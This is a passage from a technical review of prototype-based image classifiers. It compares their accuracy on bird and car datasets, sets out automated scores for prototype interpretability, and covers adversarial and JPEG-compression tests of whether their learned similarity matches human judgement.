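DINO-QPM reached 88.3% accuracy on uncropped CUB images, compared with 87.9% for a linear probe, and 94.0% on Stanford Cars, compared with 91.7%. A version with 40 features and four per class was just as accurate, so the shortest explanations in this group appear to come with a gain in accuracy over the linear probe.

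The baseline explains part of this. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their linear probe is less accurate than the one in the original DINOv2 paper, which used a different evaluation. Pardyl and colleagues got 90.4% on CUB and 93.2% on cars from a linear probe on the same type of backbone. DINO-QPM is 2.1 points less accurate than that probe on CUB and 0.8 points more accurate on cars. A linear probe is also a modest baseline for a network with four extra layers and, going by the stated sizes, roughly 11 million weights. The sparse version became much more accurate as Zimmermann and colleagues added layers.

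These layers process each patch separately, so they don't blur positions any further, but they make features harder to interpret. A reader can see where feature 24 responds, but has to infer from examples what the four layers compute.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the average patch and the CLS token, as an indication of how much information the patches contain about the whole image. It was 0.44 for the base-size DINOv2, which gave the best accuracy, and 0.02 for the large version, where accuracy dropped to 86.5%. They suggest that the large version's patches contain too little global context. Four backbones are too few to establish this, and the smallest DINOv2 had nearly the same similarity as the base size but reached only 83.4%. If they are right, though, patches classify well partly because they contain information from elsewhere in the photograph,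 which is a problem for patch-based explanations.

Some transformers store information about the whole image in patches of plain background. Versions of DINOv2 with *register tokens*, extra tokens that have no position in the image, can store it in those tokens instead. Using these versions raised DINO-QPM's accuracy on CUB from 83.3% to 88.3%, and the share of its evidence that fell on or right beside the bird from 73.5% to 95.0%.

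### DisParQ's description of an image

DisParQ, published in October 2026, learns its prototypes without any class labels. It also uses DINOv2 with register tokens, and it reduces each image to a short description:

1. The network combines features from the backbone's last four layers and enlarges the grid to 32 by 32 cells.
2. From a bank of 1,024 prototypes, it selects the 16 that fit the image best.
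3. It assigns every cell to exactly one of the 16, which divides the image into regions such as head, wing and background.
4. For each region, it calculates how the average feature differs from the prototype and stores the difference as a code called an *attribute*. Two wings can thus share a prototype and differ in their attributes.
5. A three-block transformer, the decoder, reads the regions, their positions and their attributes, and predicts the CLS token that DINOv2 computed for the image.

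Classification comes last, with a linear probe on the predicted CLS token. The table compares it with a linear probe on the original one.

| Dataset | DINOv2 alone | DisParQ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.4% | 83.2% | 0.2 |
| CUB | 90.4% | 89.4% | 1.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.2% | 91.0% | 2.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.6% | 87.8% | 0.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.0 |

On cars, a loss of 2.2 points means about a third more mistakes. The losses are still small given that each image is described in 5,792 bits, less than a quarter of the size of a CLS token stored as 768 32-bit numbers.

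The result shows that the description preserves nearly all the information a classifier needs, but not that a person could follow the classification. The regions interact inside the decoder, so DisParQ can't list the points each prototype contributes, as ProtoPNet does. Pardyl and colleagues instead remove one region at a time and record how far the class score falls. In their examples, the four most important regions accounted for 56% to 100% of all the drops. This is a reasonable test of which regions matter, but a post-hoc explanation of the decoder.

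The decoder contributes little to accuracy. When Pardyl and colleagues replaced its transformer blocks with a simple average of the regions' vectors, accuracy on PartImageNet, a dataset of objects with labelled parts, fell by only 1.3 points. It fell by 12.2 points when they removed the attributes. Most of the hidden computation that accuracy depends on therefore happens in the attributes. They probably matter even more on CUB, because all birds have heads and wings and the species differ in how these look.

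An attribute consists of 16 indices with 64 possible values each, which allows 2⁹⁶ appearances for every prototype, far too many for a person to learn. Pardyl and colleagues also found that the attributes of one prototype group by the class of the image, so the code for a wing may partly encode the bird's species. A much simpler code allows 64 appearances per prototype, which a program could display as 64 sets of example pictures. It reduced accuracy on PartImageNet by only 1.7 points, though the loss could be larger on fine-grained datasets of birds or cars.

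### How fine-tuning affects parts

In an appendix, Pardyl and colleagues report that fine-tuning the backbone improved accuracy but made the learned parts worse. The most striking example is ProtoQuant, one of the methods they compared with DisParQ, which they tested here after only its first stage, when it has a codebook but no classifier of its own. On CUB, its linear-probe accuracy rose from 80.1% with a frozen DINOv2 to 89.1% with a fine-tuned one. Its foreground purity, which measures how closely each prototype keeps to one labelled body part, fell from 44.0 to 16.3. The error in locating body parts from the prototypes rose from 11.6 to 14.5, close to the 15.5 that would result from always guessing the average position, so the prototypes had lost nearly all connection to particular parts of the bird.

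A likely reason is that training on labels makes the patches of one species resemble each other, whether they show a beak or a tail. A codebook learned afterwards then groups patches by species more than by part. If so, ProtoQuant's published accuracies on birds, which come from fine-tuned backbones, may be accompanied by less meaningful parts than a truly frozen backbone would give. Pardyl and colleagues ran this comparison on DINOv2, mostly with a single training run per setting, so the harm to the parts could be smaller or larger with ConvNeXt or DeiT.

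Fine-tuning did not always have this effect. With PIP-Net's classifier in place, fine-tuning raised accuracy on CUB from 88.8% to 90.0%, while purity fell only from 39.4 to 37.2 and the error in locating body parts decreased. During the earlier stage, when PIP-Net trains without labels, fine-tuning made PIP-Net less accurate.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the damage is avoidable. Training their added block with the ordinary classification loss lowered consistency from 63.7 to 55.6. Adding a loss term that holds each patch close to its assigned prototype raised consistency to 66.4 and slightly improved accuracy. But they kept DINOv2's original weights frozen throughout, which may also have protected the parts.

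### When the accuracy cost shrinks

The table compares networks with and without prototypes on the same type of backbone. For ProtoQuant and PIP-Net on DINOv2, the accuracies come from linear classifiers that Pardyl and colleagues trained on the prototype scores. "Tuned" means the backbone was trained on the dataset itself.

| Network | Backbone | CUB, with and without prototypes | Stanford Cars, with and without |
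|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50, tuned | 82.5% and 84.5% | 88.2% and 89.0% |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small, tuned | 86.9% and 86.9% | 91.0% and 89.9% |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny, tuned | 87.6% and 88.4% | 92.6% and 92.4% |
| ProtoQuant | DINOv2, frozen | 84.9% and 90.4% | 91.3% and 93.2% |
| PIP-Net | DINOv2, frozen | 88.9% and 90.4% | 91.4% and 93.2% |
| DINO-QPM | DINOv2, frozen | 88.3% and 87.9% | 94.0% and 91.7% |
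| DisParQ | DINOv2, frozen | 89.4% and 90.4% | 91.0% and 93.2% |

The accuracy loss is small when the backbone already separates the classes, as it does after tuning. ProtoQuant on ImageNet is a similar case, because its backbones had learned the same thousand categories in pretraining. When the backbone has never trained on the dataset, the loss depends more on the design. Accuracy fell by about 12 points with Zhu and colleagues' five averages per species, and by 5.5 points with ProtoQuant's codes.

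Some designs avoid these accuracy losses but give up some readability, because they rely on steps that are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues add a transformer block before the comparison, DINO-QPM adds four layers before its features, and DisParQ keeps fine detail in attribute codes.

PIP-Net is an important exception because it lost only 1.5 points on CUB and its last step is still a weighted sum of prototype scores. DisParQ was half a point more accurate than PIP-Net on birds and slightly less accurate on cars, so its extra steps did little for accuracy on these two tasks, though they let it learn its prototypes without labels. However, the classifier on PIP-Net's scores may use hundreds of prototypes for each prediction. ProtoQuant's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when each species kept only ten codes, which suggests that an accurate weighted sum can have far too many terms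 for a person to read.

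## Scoring prototypes automatically

A network can classify well even if its boxes are in the wrong place, or if one prototype matches a head in one photograph and a tail in the next. A few chosen examples won't show how common these faults are, so several groups have written programs that score whole networks. Each score measures one property, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

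### Whether the box contains the evidence

ProtoPNet marks a match with a box around the strongest part of the heatmap. The box can mislead because a latent patch's receptive field, the area of pixels that can influence it, usually extends far beyond the box. The field grows with each 3 by 3 convolution, which combines every grid cell with its eight neighbours. Early in the network, those neighbours are only a few pixels away, but near the end each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels, so every further convolution extends the field by 32 pixels in each direction. The last six convolutions of ResNet-34 alone widen the field by 352 pixels, which is more than the 224-pixel width of the whole photograph.

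Distant pixels usually have less influence than near ones, so the box could still be roughly right. To find out, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ran the following test on every CUB test photograph:

1. The program finds the prototype with the highest similarity score and draws the smallest box around the top 10% of its heatmap.
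2. It changes the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that prototype's score. The pixels inside stay as they were.
3. It compares the results before and after.

If the box contained all the evidence, the score would not change. The benchmark measures the change in four ways. *Location change* is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *Activation change* is the fraction of the similarity score that disappears. *Rank change* is the number of prototypes of other species that overtake the original one. The fourth measure is the loss of accuracy.

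The table shows results for four networks with a ResNet-34 backbone, each trained normally and then with the best version of a remedy that Sacha and colleagues propose.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after the pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% and 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet with remedy | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% and 74.0% |
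| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% and 75.8% |
| TesNet with remedy | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% and 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% and 76.0% |
| ProtoPool with remedy | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% and 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% and 70.4% |
| ProtoTree with remedy | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% and 78.0% |

For ProtoPNet, changes outside the box lowered the similarity score by almost a quarter on average and caused about 475 extra mistakes among the 5,794 test photographs. The box therefore leaves out pixels that can affect the prediction.

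TesNet looks far more robust, and it remained so when Sacha and colleagues trained it without its special loss terms. They suggest the main reason is that it measures similarity with a dot product instead of a distance. But part of the gap in activation change may come from ProtoPNet's logarithm, which magnifies differences between small distances. If the squared distance between a patch and a prototype rises from 0.0014 to 0.007, ProtoPNet's score drops by 24%, but the cosine similarity would fall by only 0.3%. Activation change is therefore a poor way to compare networks that score similarity differently. Rank change doesn't have this problem, and TesNet does much better on it too, so the difference in robustness is probably real.

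The remedy adds a loss term and an augmentation to training. The loss term penalises any difference between the heatmap for a photograph and the heatmap for the same photograph with everything outside the strongest region blacked out. In half of the training photographs, the augmentation covers one to six random rectangles with noise or grey.

On CUB, the augmentation alone cut ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. Adding the loss term at its highest weight lowered the change to 1.7% but erased the accuracy gain, and computing this loss makes training about 40% longer. On Stanford Cars, the augmentation alone had almost no effect on the activation change, which stayed at about 28%. With both parts, the change fell to 1.3%, and accuracy was 88.0% instead of 88.1%. At least for ProtoPNet, then, the evidence can be better placed with very little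 loss of accuracy.

Carmichael and colleagues addressed the problem in the architecture instead. Their network, PixPNet, has a shallower backbone, so each latent patch can depend on only a limited area of the image. They gave up depth so that the boxes would show the areas the patches actually depend on, and PixPNet was still more accurate than ProtoPNet.

The benchmark searches for the most harmful pixel changes, so it measures how much the surroundings can alter a score, which may be far more than they contributed in the original photograph. It also doesn't assess what a prototype shows, so a prototype of green leaves would get a perfect result if its box contained all the leaves that affected the score.

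### Consistency, stability and purity

A program can check whether a prototype stands for one part of a bird by using the 15 part positions that come with CUB. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses these positions to define two scores.

Their program places a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak of a prototype's heatmap and records which parts lie inside. It does this for all test photographs of the prototype's own species. Let a(p, k) be the share of those photographs in which the box of prototype p contains part k. Then

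consistency = share of prototypes whose largest a(p, k) is at least 0.8.

For the second score, the program adds random noise to each photograph and repeats the procedure:

stability = average share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after the noise.

*Purity*, which Nauta and colleagues introduced with PIP-Net, looks only at a prototype's ten best-matching patches:

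purity of p = (largest number of those ten patches that contain the same part) / 10.

The purity of a network is the average over its prototypes.

For example, a cardinal prototype might be tested on ten photographs of cardinals. Its box contains the beak in seven, the wing in two and the tail in one. The largest share is 0.7, so the prototype does not count as consistent. After the program adds noise, the box contains the same parts as before in six photographs, so its stability is 0.6. The ten patches that match the prototype best all contain a beak, so its purity is 1. A person who saw only those patches would call it a beak prototype and would be wrong about three of the ten test photographs.

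The table gives the scores that Huang and colleagues reported for existing networks on CUB with a ResNet-34 backbone. The last row is their own design.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8% |
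| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0% |

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five backbones, so at least two thirds of its prototypes did not consistently match the same part, even within a single species. This is hard to reconcile with the neat examples in the original paper.

Huang and colleagues built their network by changing ProtoPNet in steps. They first replaced the distance with a dot product, added a loss that makes the prototypes of a class perpendicular to each other, and chose new training settings. These fairly ordinary changes raised consistency from 15.1 to 52.9. Next, they made each class score depend only on that class's prototypes, partly because ProtoPNet's refit can give a prototype a negative weight for its own class, so that a good match lowers that class's score. This raised consistency to 67.5. Finally, they added a loss that keeps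 the spatial layout of the deep layers close to that of the shallow ones, where each cell still depends mostly on nearby pixels. This raised consistency to 70.6.

All three scores leave out a lot:

- They check where a prototype peaks and nothing else. Two wing prototypes get the same result whether they respond to colour, shape or the branch behind the wing.
- They take the heatmap's peak at face value, so a prototype can be perfectly consistent even if pixels outside the box produce much of its score.
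- They don't penalise repetition. Ten prototypes that all land on the head would get full marks. Zhu and colleagues proposed separate scores for distinctiveness and comprehensiveness because prototypes so often repeat the same concept.
- Stability also rewards some useless prototypes. If a box contains no labelled part before the noise and none afterwards, the formula counts this as a match, so a prototype that stays on the sky is perfectly stable.

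They also need labelled parts, which Stanford Cars doesn't have.

### Whether accurate networks have better prototypes

Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and their two scores generally rise together, and the results in the table fit this almost without exception. They also found that ProtoPNet was more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes, and that consistency rose during training. They attribute the link between consistency and accuracy to the mistakes a network makes when it compares the head in one photograph with the stomach in another.

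The explanation is plausible, but the pattern has other possible causes. The more accurate networks in the table are mostly newer and differ from ProtoPNet in several ways, including the similarity measure. The pattern also disappears when the design stays the same and only the backbone changes. ProtoPNet had its highest consistency scores with the VGG-19 and ResNet-152 backbones (31.6 and 28.3), but its lowest accuracy (78.0% with each). In Zhu and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, ProtoPNet had high accuracy but almost no consistency.

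Purity doesn't rise with accuracy either. The next table compares Nauta and colleagues' purity scores with the accuracies usually quoted for the same designs.

| Network | Accuracy on CUB | Purity | Backbone and pretraining for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.44 | ResNet-34, ImageNet |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.13 | ResNet-50, iNaturalist |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.35 | ResNet-50, iNaturalist |

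ProtoTree is three points more accurate than ProtoPNet, but on average only slightly more than one of a prototype's ten best-matching patches shows the part most common among them. Purity may be this low because each prototype in the tree has to divide many species into two groups, and any mixture of features that does so will lower the loss. ProtoPool is the most accurate of the three, but its prototypes are also less pure than ProtoPNet's.

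These numbers show that an accurate network can have muddled prototypes, but not that muddled prototypes make a network accurate, because ProtoTree and ProtoPool had the advantage of iNaturalist pretraining. With ResNet-34 and ImageNet pretraining, Huang and colleagues measured only 70.1% for ProtoTree, which would put it well below ProtoPNet. Sacha and colleagues report 82.5% for what they describe as the same backbone and pretraining, so even how the three networks rank by accuracy is uncertain.

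### Tuning a network for its scores

If accuracy doesn't guarantee good prototypes, a researcher can include the scores in the search for training settings. Willard and colleagues did this in their second round of tuning with ProtoPNeXt. Instead of accuracy alone, the search maximised

accuracy × (sparsity + consistency + stability) / 3.

The second factor is the *prototype score*. Sparsity is a new measure that is higher for networks with fewer prototypes. For ordinary prototypes that cover one grid cell, it equals the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes. A network with ten prototypes for each of 200 species has a sparsity of 0.1, and one with a single prototype per species has a sparsity of 1.

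With ResNet-50, the prototype score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, a gain of 13.8 points. Accuracy on full CUB images fell from 86.4% to 86.2%, a difference of about 12 photographs. With two other backbones, the score rose by 13.6 and 13.0 points, while accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.6 percentage points. Each search had the same computing budget as before.

But a higher prototype score doesn't necessarily mean that the individual prototypes are better, because the score also rewards having fewer of them. The tuned ResNet-50 network has 253 prototypes, which gives it a sparsity of 79. If the earlier network had 531, the reduction would explain the whole gain of 13.8 points with no change in consistency or stability. Willard and colleagues say that the tuned networks are also more consistent and more stable, and their pictures of the best-matching patches support this. The tuned network's prototype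 score of 81.4 and sparsity of 79 imply that its consistency and stability average about 83, compared with about 62 for the best ResNet-50 network that Huang and colleagues tested, which also used iNaturalist pretraining.

Willard and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weighting of the three measures is arbitrary and that good prototypes have other qualities that none of them captures. Once a program has chosen settings for their high consistency, that consistency is no longer independent evidence that people will understand the prototypes. Because consistency depends on CUB's part labels, the same search would not work on a dataset that has only class labels.

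### Many measures on the same networks

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) applies 22 measures, 13 of them new to this field, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. All three networks had a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on ImageNet and a 7 by 7 grid of cells. The measures include how far prototypes move when an image changes slightly, how much they differ from one another, and how much background they include.

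PIP-Net did best overall. Its prototypes peaked in clearly different places, whereas ProtoPNet's often overlapped. PIP-Net's prototypes also moved least under small changes in brightness, noise and compression. This is expected because PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered images, and the test alters images in similar ways. PIP-Net was also the most accurate of the three on CUB, at 74.0%, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool.

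Pruning removed about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, but the remaining prototypes covered roughly as much background as before, and accuracy fell by about one point. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the removed prototypes had still contributed to the classification.

They drew their boxes with prototypical relevance propagation, which traces a similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels. This should be more faithful than enlarging a 7 by 7 map, but adding noise outside the boxes still affected the scores. The boxes were most reliable for PIP-Net and least for ProtoPool.

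Consistency was low for every network, including PIP-Net, and this finding has the widest implications. Schlinge and colleagues say that a prototype may show one clear concept in a single photograph but usually stands for several across the test set. They contrast this with the much better purity that the PIP-Net paper reported from the ten best matches. The cardinal example above shows how both results can be true.

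Their consistency formula averages over the parts, whereas Huang and colleagues took the largest value. If that average covers all 15 parts, a prototype that lands on only the beak in every photograph would score just 1/15, or 7%, and one whose location varies across the whole bird could score higher. Low values on this measure are therefore weak evidence that prototypes are inconsistent.

The networks' accuracies on birds and cars were also 5 to 10% below the published ones, and PIP-Net had a much coarser grid than in its original version. Schlinge and colleagues accept this and say that they wanted to see which properties survive imperfect training. The study is therefore useful to someone who plans to train such a network on new data, but less informative about how good the designs can be.

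### How many matches guarantee a prediction

The scores so far judge prototypes one at a time. A separate question is whether the few matches that a person sees are enough to explain the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate the problem with a made-up network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes:

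| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in photograph A | Similarity in photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Photograph A gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies the bird as a royal penguin. Its strongest match is to a royal's beak, with a score of 8. Photograph B has the same strongest match with the same score, but the network classifies it as an emperor, by 137 points to 115. An explanation that lists only the strongest match would be the same for both photographs, so it cannot be the full reason for either prediction.

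An *abductive latent explanation* is a set of matches sufficient to guarantee the network's prediction, so every image that satisfies the conditions in the set must get the same class. In the simplest version, the program lists matches one at a time, starting with the strongest. Each new entry also limits the unlisted prototypes, because none of them can score higher than the last one listed. After each step, the program checks the worst case, in which the unlisted prototypes take the permitted values that most favour a rival class. It stops when the predicted class still wins in that case.

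For photograph A, the royal's beak alone does not guarantee the prediction, because the other prototypes could score up to 8. The second entry is the emperor's neck patch, which scores 3, so no unlisted prototype can score higher than 3. In the worst case, emperor gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points and royal gets 15 + 80 = 95, so the two matches guarantee the prediction. The second match is evidence for emperor, the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because it rules out any stronger evidence for that species.

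Real networks need far more matches. In the 2025 experiments, a ProtoPNet trained on CUB needed 239 on average, 217 when the prediction was right and 352 when it was wrong. On Stanford Cars, the averages were 12 for right predictions and 141 for wrong ones. Soria and colleagues suggest that a large set could be a sign that a prediction is unreliable. This makes sense, because when a class wins by a small margin, there is little room for uncertainty about the unlisted prototypes.

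A second version uses geometry, so that knowing a patch's distance from one prototype limits its possible distances from all the others. If a patch is at distance 0.1 from a wing prototype, and that prototype is at distance 2 from a head prototype, the patch must be between 1.9 and 2.1 from the head prototype. The program then removes every pair of patch and prototype that it doesn't need to guarantee the prediction. On CUB, this version still needed 671 pairs when the prediction was correct and all 98,000 when it was wrong.

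*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to networks that don't use ordinary distances. The table gives the set sizes on CUB for the simplest version.

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of matches | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 218 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 | 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 44 |
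| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 38 |

PIP-Net's sets are by far the smallest, because nearly all of its weights are zero and the unlisted prototypes can add little to a rival class's score. For PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian network, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so most photographs probably need fewer matches than the average and a few need very many. TesNet, the most accurate network in the table, has the second smallest sets, so short guarantees don't seem to conflict with accuracy here.

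Soria and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, because ten matches almost never guarantee the prediction. This conclusion is too harsh for a reader who only wants to know how the model scored one photograph. The ten rows for a species correctly list the points each match contributed, even if another photograph with the same ten matches would get a different label. The criticism does apply when a reader treats the rows as a rule, such as "birds with this head and this wing are Lincoln's sparrows".

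The sets are also larger than necessary. The worst case can combine similarity scores that no real photograph would produce, such as when every unlisted part of the predicted species is completely absent and the rival species matches strongly. The networks in the comparison also still had all their prototypes, and pruning or merging them would make the sets smaller.

A guarantee of this kind covers only which label the network will give. The label may still be wrong, and the matching patches need not look alike or show anything a person could name. Even PIP-Net's short sets may be hard to read, since *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows some PIP-Net prototypes whose patches have no clear concept in common.

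## Testing similarity with image changes people barely see

Part labels can show which part of the bird a prototype matches, but not whether the network and a person agree about what looks alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested for this agreement by changing bird photographs so slightly that a person would still see the same bird, then checking whether ProtoPNet still found the same matches.

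### A condition with two directions

A match between two patches only explains a prediction to a person who also finds them similar. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the following holds:

two patches look similar to the network ⇔ two patches look similar to a person.

The network should give two patches a high similarity score if and only if a person sees them as alike. One counterexample in either direction breaks this condition.

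No network could meet this standard literally, because it covers every possible pair of patches and people disagree about likeness. A failure matters more if it could happen with photographs the network will be used on. Even a network that met the standard might judge likeness by different features than a person does. For example, it might agree with a person about every pair of wings but compare their texture, while the person compares their shape.

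Hoffmann and colleagues did not collect human similarity ratings. They relied on changes small enough that nobody would mistake one body part for another.

### A head prototype on a stomach

The first experiment looks for patches that the network finds similar and a person does not. Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones, and followed Chen and colleagues' set-up. The attack works like this:

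1. The program takes a test photograph that the network classifies correctly and picks one of the best-matching prototypes, such as a head prototype that matches the bird's head.
2. It picks another place in the photograph, such as the stomach.
3. It calculates the prototype's average similarity score at the new place minus its average score at the old one.
4. It adjusts the pixels in the relevant patches to increase this difference, and repeats this 40 times. No colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may end up more than 8 away from where it started.

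That limit is about 3% of the scale, and the altered photographs look the same as the originals. In one example, the head prototype matched the stomach more strongly after the alteration than it had matched the head before. Several of the new matches scored around 4 or higher, which is very high for these networks.

The predicted species stayed correct. ProtoPNet doesn't use the position of a match, so a head prototype that matches a stomach adds as many points to its species as one that matches a head with the same score.

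Hoffmann and colleagues ran the attack on 200 randomly chosen test photographs that the network had classified correctly, trying the five best-matching prototypes in each. They counted the attack as successful if at least one of the five then matched the new place better than the old one. It succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because it only has to move the match for one of five prototypes, and any other position on the grid counts. Some successes are therefore less serious than matching a head prototype to a stomach. Still, the rates show that almost any correct prediction can come with at least one misplaced match.

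The program needs access to the network to calculate this noise, so it does not arise by accident. Huang and colleagues use random noise for their stability score, which is a much gentler test, so a prototype could be stable on that score and still be easy to move with calculated noise.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, explain why a deep backbone makes such attacks possible. If a classifier compares images with prototypes directly, the distances show how much an image can change before the prediction flips. With a backbone, the distances only describe the latent space, and an unconstrained backbone can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change there.

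### Compression as a hidden clue

The second experiment, which needs no attacker, looks for patches that a person finds similar but the network scores as dissimilar. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all photographs of those species as JPEGs at a quality setting of 20%, and left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces in the image. At this fairly strong setting, a careful viewer might notice the compression, but the birds look the same.

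A network trained on this set can use compression as a clue to the species. The table shows the networks' accuracy on test photographs compressed in the same pattern and on the same photographs uncompressed. The second column gives the accuracy of the ordinary ProtoPNets from the first experiment.

| Backbone | Ordinary training | Half the species compressed, same pattern in the test | Half the species compressed, no compression in the test |
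|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

When the test photographs followed the same pattern, the networks were 2.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than the ordinary ones, probably because compression had ruled out half the species. A researcher who tested them only on photographs from the same sources would have seen an improvement.

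The overall accuracies also understate the loss on the compressed species. Photographs of the 100 untouched species are identical in both tests, so the network's predictions for them don't change, and the whole loss falls on the other half. With ResNet-18, an overall loss of 35.4 points means a loss of about 71 points on the compressed species. If the network was equally accurate on both halves in the first test, it identified only about 9% of these birds correctly in the second. It had presumably learned that a photograph without traces of compression shows one of the untouched species.

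The explanations did not reveal this. For a compressed photograph, the network paired a prototype with a patch that a person would also find similar. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave it the uncompressed version, the score for the same prototype dropped sharply. They also examined the 75 highest scores for one photograph per backbone. Removing the compression moved different prototypes to the top, so the main reasons for the prediction changed. They would have stayed the same if all scores had fallen in proportion.

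Real datasets can have the same fault. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that in many datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images, the real and generated pictures differ in compression and size, and that detectors learn from these differences. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where such hidden clues are harder to spot than in pictures of birds.

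Their experiment is an extreme case, though, because compression depended entirely on the species. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the link between class and JPEG settings in ImageNet on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link), and found a value of 0.047 for the standard thousand categories. On that scale, the link in the bird experiment is 1.

### What the remedies cost

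The usual defence against crafted noise is *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on photographs that a program has altered to mislead it. Hoffmann and colleagues tried a fast version. In the table, "accuracy under attack" is measured with noise designed to change the predicted species, and the last column shows how often the attack that moves a prototype's match succeeds.

| Backbone and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Matches moved |
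|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training made misplaced matches much rarer, but with ResNet-18 it lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, which meant about 1,130 extra mistakes on the CUB test set. That drop is several times ProtoPNet's usual loss relative to its black-box baseline. Few users would accept it for protection that still fails on a third of the photographs, unless they expected someone to tamper with the images.

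The remedy for compression lowers accuracy much less. During training, the program compressed each photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species. Accuracy on uncompressed test photographs was then 76.3% with ResNet-18 (0.6 points higher than with ordinary training), 77.7% with ResNet-34 (1.9 points lower) and 76.3% with VGG-19 (0.1 points lower). The strongest prototypes still changed when the compression was removed, but much less than with ordinary training.

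This remedy is probably better at preventing the problem than fixing it. The high accuracy on uncompressed photographs suggests that the networks had trained on clean photographs of every species. If half the species had been available only in compressed form, a clean photograph would still have indicated that the bird belonged to the other half. Someone with such a collection can't restore the lost detail, but could compress the clean photographs to match if they knew that compression was the problem.

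Other remedies change the network. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) keeps the prototypes far apart in the latent space. In its examples of failed attacks, the noise lowered the scores of the best-matching prototypes, but the patches did not come close enough to other prototypes to change the prediction. This protects the predicted species but does less against the stomach attack, which keeps the same prototype and changes only where in the image it matches.

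Khan and colleagues limit how much the backbone can magnify changes to the image. If a classifier's prediction stays the same under any shift of up to 1 in the latent space, and the backbone magnifies image changes at most tenfold, then the prediction stays the same under any image change of up to 0.1. During training, the program adds random noise to the images and penalises the backbone when it magnifies the noise too much. On handwritten digits, this network kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack that reduced the accuracy of the unconstrained networks to almost zero. But the program checks the limit only on random samples, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold beyond them. Khan and colleagues tested the predictions but not where the prototypes match, and they did not try the method on a fine-grained task such as identifying bird species.

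### Whether explanations have a problem of their own

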